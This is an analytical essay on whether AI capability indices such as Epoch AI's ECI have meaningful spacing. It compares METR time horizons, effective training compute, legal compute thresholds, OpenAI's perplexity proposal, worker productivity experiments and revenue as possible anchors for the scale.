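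The table defines the horizon by comparison with people, much as Richard Ngo did when he described a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month. METR's horizon uses a fixed success rate instead, but it can also become infinite. METR includes only tasks that some person has completed, and it ignores failed human attempts when calculating a task's length. A system that could complete at least half of such tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues accept that this would be true of an artificial general intelligence.

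They also applied their method to the people who had been timed on the tasks and got a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is too low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. Taken at face value, it would put o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes, ahead of the professionals whose working time defines the unit.

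An infinite horizon cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. In the example above, a steady improvement in the AI's daily reliability would appear as a curve that bends upwards and goes off the chart on the day the AI matches the person. A reader might mistake this for an explosion in capability, although the AI was improving no faster than before. The line relating the ECI to the logarithm of the horizon would also have to bend, since a model with an infinite horizon would still have a finite ECI.

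## Can training compute serve as the unit?

A working-time horizon can become infinite, and measuring it takes skilled people's time. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, has neither drawback. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the number of operations forms a ratio scale.

Capability also rises fairly regularly with compute. When Ho and colleagues plotted their capability scores against the logarithm of training compute, the scores rose roughly in a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute should then add the same number of points, whatever the starting level. If that held for all models, an ECI point would have a physical meaning as a fixed percentage increase in training compute.

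### Effective compute

Raw training compute can't serve as the unit for all models, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. It is the number of operations that an older, fixed training recipe would have needed to match the model. If a new recipe is four times as efficient as the old one, a run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25.

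Tom Davidson made the idea central to a 2023 report on AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He multiplied physical compute by a factor for the quality of the algorithms, and asked how much additional effective compute developers would need to get from AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) to a much wider audience with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He put the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute and expected another such step by 2027. He put the trend at half an order of magnitude a year from bigger training runs and another half from better algorithms. He separately considered gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools.

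### From operations to ECI points

The equation that Ho and colleagues use to link the two quantities is:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability in the paper's units, F is its training compute in operations, and the constant b represents the quality of the recipe. The slope k is the capability added by each unit of ln F, so ten times the compute adds k × ln 10, or about 2.30 × k.

To find k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe. They had enough data for three families of four models each, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The mean slope is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 of the paper's units, or about 9 ECI points. One ECI point corresponds to about 28% more compute. The table gives the same conversions for each family. It also shows how much more compute would account for the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (high) if both had the same recipe.

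| Family | k | ECI points for 10× compute | GPT-4 to GPT-5, in orders of magnitude | The same, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 10 | 2.5 | 340× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 11 | 2.3 | 190× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 7 | 3.8 | 6,300× |
| Mean | 0.168 | 9 | 2.7 | 520× |

The slopes range from 7 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. Over a whole generation jump, that range becomes a thirtyfold disagreement about compute, because the error is in the exponent. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, but they found no good reason to drop it. The table also extrapolates from the LLaMA and LLaMA 2 slopes. The largest model in each of these families has only about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so the slopes are estimated over roughly one order of magnitude of compute but applied over nearly three.

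The multiples in the last column also depend on the index more than they appear to. An old recipe with constant b₀ would need exp((C − b₀)/k) operations to reach capability C. The only variable in that expression is C, so effective compute calculated this way is the capability score exponentiated, which is the rescaling in Lord's argument. Saying that GPT-5 had 520 times the effective compute of GPT-4 therefore restates the 24-point gap between their scores. The only outside information is in k, which comes from twelve models by one company.

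Still, the equation allows a comparison with Aschenbrenner's trend. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, which at the mean slope is a 26-fold yearly rise in effective compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. He had counted on about one. The difference could easily be unhobbling, since benchmark scores include its effects and his yearly figure does not. (With the LLaMA 2 slope the rise would be 16-fold, and with the LLaMA 3.1 slope nearly 100-fold.)

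### How fast do recipes improve?

Once k is known, the formula b = C − k × ln F gives each model's recipe quality, b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. With k = 0.168, this rise cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

An error in k affects this estimate twice. If k is too low, the calculation attributes too little of the progress to compute and too much to algorithms, and then converts each unit of algorithmic progress into too large a compute saving. The estimated yearly saving is fourfold with the LLaMA 2 slope (95% interval 1 to 10, where 1 means no algorithmic improvement) and twentyfold with the LLaMA 3.1 slope (7 to 50).

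Other methods don't narrow the estimate much. Fitting a single line through all models with known compute gives a higher k of 0.22 and a compute saving of 2.7-fold a year. This probably understates the saving, since later models have both more compute and better recipes, and fitting one line counts the gains from both as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues also estimated the saving without k, by sorting models into narrow bands of capability and tracking the lowest training compute in each band over time. The yearly savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that this method can easily go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that fivefold saving as a monthly rate of progress would give a 244-million-fold improvement in a year (5^12).

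The NanoGPT speedrun provides one cleaner measurement, though only on a very small scale. Volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standardised hardware, and only the training method may change. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. Over roughly two years, that is a five- to sixfold speed-up per year, close to the index's central estimate. But the volunteers tune their methods to one tiny task, and some of these methods may be useless in a run of 10^26 operations.

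### If the slope itself changes

All of this assumes that better recipes raise b and leave k unchanged, so that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that an old recipe has a slope of 0.15, a new one has a slope of 0.20, and the two are equally good at 10^22 operations. To match a new-recipe model trained on 10^24 operations, the old recipe would need 4.6 × 10^24, about 5 times as much. To match one trained on 10^26, it would need 2.15 × 10^27, about 22 times as much.

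Effective compute then has no single value, because it depends on the size of the run as well as the recipe used for comparison. A tenfold increase in compute would also add 8 ECI points under the old recipe and 11 under the new. Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test for this. Their rough estimates of progress at a fixed compute budget range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, and the highest are at the smallest and largest budgets, where they have few models.

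### Where compute and capability part ways

Even if k were known exactly, training compute has become a poor guide to a model's score on the index. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because extra post-training on a smaller model improved results more than another giant pretraining run would have. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, comes afterwards. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on the paper's scale, a gap that should have taken 28 times as much compute at the mean slope. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores slightly above GPT-4.5.

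Reasoning models are the main cause. They use compute to work through a problem before answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. In the early edition of the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.4 ECI points higher with extended reasoning than without it. Tripling the training compute would add as much, but the model's training was the same in both cases. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These rates correspond to yearly increases in effective compute of about 33-fold and 4.5-fold.

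Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a small model trained on a larger model's outputs gets some of the benefit of compute that its own training run doesn't include. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate, though they say they can't always identify them. They think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. The same uncertainty applies to synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models.

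Small models can get very close to the frontier this way or by other, undisclosed means. Epoch AI describes GPT-5 mini as a smaller version of OpenAI's flagship. Its profile of the model, *GPT-5 mini*, gives it 146 points, one below Grok 4, which took about five times as much compute as the full-sized GPT-5. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so even these comparisons rely on outsiders' estimates. That is presumably also why the slopes come from LLaMA models, whose training Meta documented. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google knows whether their recipes have the same k.

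### The legal threshold of 10^25 operations

Lawmakers nevertheless use compute as a stand-in for capability. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission and takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Two models trained with the same recipe, one at each threshold, would differ by about 9 ECI points.

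GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so the European threshold of 10^25 was just below the best models of 2023. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better training recipes raise capability at a fixed amount of compute by about 7 ECI points a year, with a range of 2 to 12. If that rate held from 2023 to 2026, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 would score about 21 points more than one trained with the same amount in 2023, which is most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At that rate, a developer could also match GPT-4 in 2026 with about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. Newer recipes make up for a tenfold difference in compute in about 16 months, or between 8 and 21 months depending on the slope.

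The threshold is easier to defend as a first filter than as a measure, because a developer knows the size of a run before there is a model to test. Under the Act, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the class. Developers can contest it, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the number. The Act's recitals count compute for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, which closes part of the gap that distillation opens, but they don't count the compute a model uses while answering.

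### Measuring the base model by its prediction loss

Training compute is a measure of the computation a developer used, and an alternative is to measure what pretraining achieved. OpenAI's chief scientist made the detailed case for using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, eight days before the OpenAI essay that called perplexity a promising basis for thresholds. He argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training one very large predictor of text, so the quality of that predictor is what should be tracked. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been through pretraining alone.

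Log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (word or word fragment) that came next. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI associates with different levels. The middle column below converts the loss into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

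| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New capabilities expected, kind unknown |

A fixed fall in loss has a fixed meaning. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, by storing likely text in few bits, and the loss gives the length of the compressed file. At GPT-3.5's level, 1,000 tokens of code take about 1,430 bits, and at GPT-4's level about 1,310. Each further fall of 0.01 saves 14 bits, at any point on the scale. Loss also has a true zero, perfect prediction, so it forms a ratio scale, as compute does.

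The problem is again how to convert the measured quantity into capability. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows its value. According to Mint's *Explained*, he expects smaller falls in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 then removes about a quarter of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of it. If the floor is 0.30, the two falls remove 14% and 20%. Equal steps in loss would be equal steps in capability only by coincidence, and Pachocki also says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

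A measure of pretraining can miss large gains in capability, as the published loss series shows. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's ECI score had already risen 24 points by GPT-5. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but GPT-4.5 scores about 138 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 Pro about 161. No fixed conversion between loss and ECI points could fit both the loss data and those gaps. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses, since step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity.

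Part of the flat stretch may come from a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. It switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the series doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that compressed the file exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. That difference equals about two years of progress at the slow rate of 2022 to 2025. Reporting the loss per character would remove the problem.

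### A sudden fall in 2026

After the flat stretch, the loss fell steeply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Using perplexity instead of its logarithm would lower that ratio only to about six, so the result doesn't depend on this choice of scale. However, the evidence is limited to a handful of recent models and one small test set. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

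Several people have offered less dramatic interpretations than a general speed-up in AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity at once. If so, the steep line mostly reflects catching up and should flatten when the backlog runs out. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Raschka (2026) draws a more modest conclusion, stated in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. All these interpretations fit the same 13 models, and loss curves from other companies would help distinguish them.

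*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Loss as a limit

Beyond a shared chart, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date. It also reports objections from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and from Microsoft's AI chief, who says different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

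Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure it was exactly the right one but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. This gives perplexity an advantage over the 10^25 rule. A developer that doubles the efficiency of its pretraining can stay under a compute limit and still build a better model, but the improvement would show up in the loss.

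However, developers could also get around a limit on loss. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could keep its base model at the agreed limit and still improve the finished product through post-training and longer reasoning, which is roughly how OpenAI got from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Kaplan thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks.

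## Do equal steps on the scale have equal effects in the world?

Compute and prediction loss describe how a developer made a model, but employers and governments mostly want to know what a better model will change. Even if equal steps on an index are equal amounts of capability, their effects could differ. One more point could change nothing at one level and a great deal at another, just as one more degree does little to ice at −10°C but melts it at 0°C. Epoch AI's claim that the scale is linear applies to capability, not to its effects.

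### Why effects can come in thresholds

Many jobs consist of a series of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task only 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 95% per step it completes 60% of such tasks, and at 99% it completes 90%.

Each step in the next table raises capability by one logit, which would be about 5 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI.

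| Chance on one step | Chance on all ten steps | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | |
| 73% | 4% | 4 |
| 88% | 28% | 24 |
| 95% | 62% | 33 |
| 98% | 83% | 22 |
| 99.3% | 94% | 10 |

A user who sees only whether the whole task succeeds would notice almost no change after the first step up the scale, then a sudden breakthrough over the next two. The threshold also depends on how many steps the task has. If it has a hundred, a 99% success rate on each gives a 37% chance of completing the task, and the agent would need 99.9% on each to reach 90%.

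The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them. If the agent notices and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, and it completes 82% of the ten-step tasks. Learning to check its own work could therefore matter more than getting better at any single step.

Adoption adds another kind of threshold. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking an AI's attempt takes half an hour, and an unnoticed error wastes ten hours. The person chooses the way of working that takes the least time overall.

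| AI's chance of success | Cheapest way of working | Minutes saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | without AI | 0 |
| 50% | either | 0 |
| 90% | use the AI and check | 24 |
| 99% | use the AI without checking | 54 |
| 99.9% | use the AI without checking | 59 |

Each row is between 2.2 and 2.4 logits above the one before, so the steps in capability are nearly equal, but the savings are 0, 24, 30 and 5 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that METR's 50% time horizon doesn't address reliable performance at all. He is right in this example, because a model at 50% saves nothing. But if checking took five minutes instead of thirty, using the AI would save time at success rates above about 8%. Programmers who can run automatic tests can often check work that quickly, which may be one reason they adopted AI early.

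### Two experiments with thirteen models

The most direct way to measure the effect of capability is to randomly assign workers different models and time them. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this with 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help, then five more with one of thirteen language models or, in the control group, with no model. Each text took about ten minutes. Three experienced translators graded the translations, and a high grade earned a bonus.

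Access to any model cut average translation time from 601 to 414 seconds. Among the models, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The time reduction per tenfold increase was 21.1% for translators who had been slower than the median on the text they translated without a model, and 4.9% for the faster half.

The second experiment, reported in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in compute was a reduction in task time of about 6%. This estimate is weak, because a result at least that large would occur by chance about 31% of the time if compute had no effect. The trend by release date is better supported, with each later year of models cutting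 task time by about 8%. On tasks that required outside tools, such as building slides, the yearly reduction was only 4.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants used a plain chat interface, so the experiment probably understates what current agents can do. The study's registration listed sixteen models and also included solicitors and software engineers, but the paper covers thirteen models and neither profession.

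At the LLaMA slopes, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points. One point would then save translators about 1.4% of their time and the other professionals about 0.7%. This conversion is rough because the thirteen models don't share a training recipe, but the yearly figure gives a similar 0.6% or so per point for the professionals. The 24-point jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would shorten their tasks by about 14%, although METR's horizon rose from 4 minutes to more than 3 hours between the same two models.

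Merali also had experts grade the quality of what the models produced on their own for the analytical tasks. The grades rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People working with a model scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, improving the work of weak models and making the work of the strongest ones worse. The steps between these models therefore had equal effects on the quality of the joint work, but only because none of them had any effect. Merali attributes this to users pulling the work back towards their own level. A firm could avoid that loss by changing who does what, so the same models might have a much larger effect a few years later.

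Merali extrapolates the 8% yearly saving over the next decade and arrives at a productivity gain of about 20% for the US economy:

0.199 (share of tasks exposed to AI) × 1.751 (productivity gain on them) × 0.57 (labour's share of costs) ≈ 0.20

The middle number is an average for the decade that combines today's gain of 81% with five more years of 8% savings. If models stopped improving, that number would be 0.81 and the forecast would be about 9%. So more than half of the forecast depends on assuming that every future year of progress saves the same proportion of time. Both experiments fitted a straight line through all the models, which estimates the average saving per step but doesn't test whether later steps save as much as earlier ones.

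### Revenue per ECI point

Every AI developer already measures revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 17% per point.

Todd's figures for the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, allow a check. If the frontier rose 14 points a year throughout, the exchange rate would be:

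| Year | Revenue growth | ECI points per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2-fold | 28 |
| 2025 | 4.7-fold | 21 |
| 2026 (annualised, early months) | 8-fold | 16 |

In early 2026, a tenfold rise in revenue corresponded to about 15 points on the scale, but in 2024 it corresponded to nearly twice as many. Either each point became more valuable, as one would expect if models were crossing thresholds of usefulness, or something other than capability was increasing sales.

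Differences between companies point to the second explanation, at least in part. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times, though both were releasing models near the frontier. Some of the difference may come from coding skills that customers pay for but that count only lightly toward the ECI, and some from Anthropic catching up. Price, marketing and chip supply matter too. Using revenue to measure capability assumes that these other influences stay constant or change in step with the index.

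Spending can also jump within weeks. The median daily value of coding agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. The frontier gains little more than one ECI point in a month, so the rule predicts a rise of about 20%, but the actual rise was 62%.

### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. The gap could arise because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If it is 36% of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while the rest stays the same, releases rise by 30%. Even if writing code took no time at all, they would rise by only 56%. A large gain on a coding benchmark may therefore do little for customers until reviewing, testing and deciding what to build speed up as well.

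AI research has the same structure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026 edition) warns that a failure at any point in the research process can hold up the whole loop, and that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. Todd estimates that the AI tools of spring 2026 made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, but that this would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2 times, because progress also needs compute. Later evidence suggests a larger effect. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

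### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI also measures how often agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. An automated classifier judges whether each task succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

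The odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks rose 2.9-fold in seven months. Over that time the frontier gained about 8 points at Epoch AI's rate of 14 a year, or nearly 10 at the 16.4 a year that TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives for OpenAI's internal version of the index. The odds therefore multiplied by 1.12 to 1.14 per point, close to the rough estimate for FrontierMath. On this evidence, the odds of success on OpenAI's research tasks rise with capability much as they do on an ordinary benchmark. At this rate, a 90% success rate would be another 18 to 22 points away.

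Progress was uneven across types of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others that TechRadar and the Russian site iXBT took from the same report. The iXBT article is *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
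| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 2.4 logits, or about 20 ECI points at the rate just calculated. That is the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. One more point therefore can't have the same effect on both kinds of work.

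Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may learn to delegate only what agents do well, which raises the success rate even if the agents haven't improved, or they may trust better agents with harder work, which hides progress.

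### Naam's argument and the replies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. The longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long inside Google and about sixteen inside OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon based on ECI scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

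A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know theirs. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of about ten, which leaves a factor of three or four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in METR's human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would change METR's doubling time by less than 10%. However, counting failed human attempts would make the horizons 28% to 47% longer, which would widen Naam's gap.

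A constant gap would also matter less than its size suggests, because, as Naam concedes, even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings, which a steady exponential trend would close in a few years. His claim about growth matters more, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of it. If the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale), one can draw the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

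| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% length doubled about every five months, not far behind METR's trend, but the 80% length hardly grew. Both sides may therefore be right. Agents got better at long tasks much faster than they became reliable at short ones, so progress was rapid for users who accept a 50% success rate but small for those who need reliability. The 80% lengths are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those used in the calculation.

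Benchmark designers also choose tasks that a program can mark. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real workplace tasks connect to other tasks, their goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's own list of differences between its tests and real work, quoted by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, includes automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, loose limits on resources and few tasks that punish mistakes. The last difference matters for chains of steps, where a single mistake does the most damage. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. If so, the gap between benchmarks and practice should be largest for tasks that depend on judgment.

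### Choosing the scale by its effects

Economists who study schooling address the problem of arbitrary test scales by anchoring scores to outcomes. The basic idea is to estimate the average outcome at each score and use that estimate in place of the score. Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010), in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, anchored children's test scores to outcomes in adult life.

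Suppose pupils who score 10, 20 and 30 on a test go on to earn an average of $20,000, $22,000 and $30,000 a year. Both steps are 10 points on the test, but on a scale anchored to earnings the upper step is four times as large as the lower one. Suppose also that 60%, 85% and 90% of them, respectively, finish school. On a scale anchored to finishing school, the lower step is five times as large as the upper one.

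Anchoring answers Lord's objection that any order-preserving rescaling fits the test data equally well. If the publisher squared every score, pupils who had scored 10, 20 and 30 would now score 100, 400 and 900, but their average earnings would still be $20,000, $22,000 and $30,000, so the anchored scale wouldn't change. Somebody still has to decide whether to count the outcome in dollars or percentages. A rise from $20,000 to $22,000 and one from $30,000 to $33,000 are both 10%, but the second is $1,000 larger. That choice depends on what people value, and they can debate it openly.

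For AI, one index would need several anchored scales. The following rough figures all refer to a gain of 15 ECI points.

| Outcome | Change that goes with 15 ECI points |
|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 8 times as long |
| Revenue of AI developers (AI Futures Project's estimate) | 10 times as high |
| Odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | 5 to 7 times as high |
| Time that professionals with AI help need for a task | 9% shorter |
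| Quality of professionals' analytical work with AI help | no measurable change |

These are averages over the range of models each source covered. To build an anchored scale, researchers would need the full curve, so they would have to measure the same outcome with many models of different strength, including old ones that developers may have withdrawn. They would also need to assign models to workers or firms at random, because otherwise nobody can separate the effect of a better model from the effects of the lower prices, better tools and more experienced users that arrive with it.

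Merali's experiments come closest to testing whether equal steps have equal effects, but they are too small. If the models are evenly spread, measuring how the saving per step differs between the weaker and stronger halves takes about sixteen times as many participants as measuring the average saving per step with the same precision. For the second experiment, that would be at least 8,000 professionals. Nobody can run such an experiment on the whole economy to measure effects on company revenue or the pace of research, though a large firm could give different teams different models for several months.

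An anchored scale also goes out of date. A strong model has a larger effect once workers learn to leave its drafts alone or a firm automates its reviews, so researchers have to estimate the curve again. And because anchoring only stretches or compresses the index, it can't correct the order of the models. If Anthropic's models earn more than expected from their ECI because customers value coding agents, rescaling the ECI won't fix that. The index would have to weight each benchmark by how well it predicts the outcome, and those weights would differ between a translation agency and a software company.

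## Which forecasts survive a change of scale?

Nobody has yet anchored the ECI to outcomes, so most forecasters extrapolate the index as it stands. Only some of their conclusions depend on the spacing between its scores. The table sorts common statements by whether they pass the rescaling test, meaning they stay true under every reasonable order-preserving change of scale.

| Statement | What it relies on | Does it survive? |
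|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5 | order | yes |
| GLM-5.1, from China's Z.ai, passed GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 came out | order and dates | yes |
| Progress is linear | equal spacing | only on some scales |
| Progress has doubled its pace | the ratio of two gaps | only on some scales |
| This model is twice as capable | a true zero | no, not even on the ECI itself |

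The forecast "progress is linear" is safer when restated as a prediction about test results. At 14 ECI points a year, the formula multiplies the best models' odds of success by the same factor every year, about 3 on WeirdML and 19 on ARC-AGI. This prediction stays the same whatever scale is used for capability. But it soon stops being useful, because at a 19-fold yearly rise the best models go from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI in 18 months.

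### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that frontier progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it. Ho and colleagues originally found the acceleration by fitting two straight lines and estimating from the data where the lines meet. The later slope (0.689 units a year) is 1.95 times the earlier one (0.352). When they added models from before 2023, the ratio dropped to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

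Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. Their rule reported an acceleration whenever the later slope was at least twice the earlier one, and it usually detected a real doubling within two or three months. But it also falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Someone who initially thought a doubling was as likely as not should therefore be at most about 72% confident after such a report, even if the rule never misses a real doubling. The historical ratio of 1.95 is just below the rule's threshold. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging cases for closer study, but their web summary gives the detection time without the false-alarm rate.

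The simulated benchmarks also get harder at a steady pace, so the 38% doesn't account for the possibility that the benchmarks changed in character at about the time the models did.

The rate before the break rests on very little data. In Epoch AI's table, the frontier rises from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or 7.9 points a year. GLaM's interval, 89 to 116, is wider than the whole 18-point gain. The rate also depends on the starting date. GPT-4 Turbo is only about 1.4 points above the original GPT-4, which came out 13 months earlier, so starting the chart at GPT-4 would show progress speeding up about twelvefold rather than twofold.

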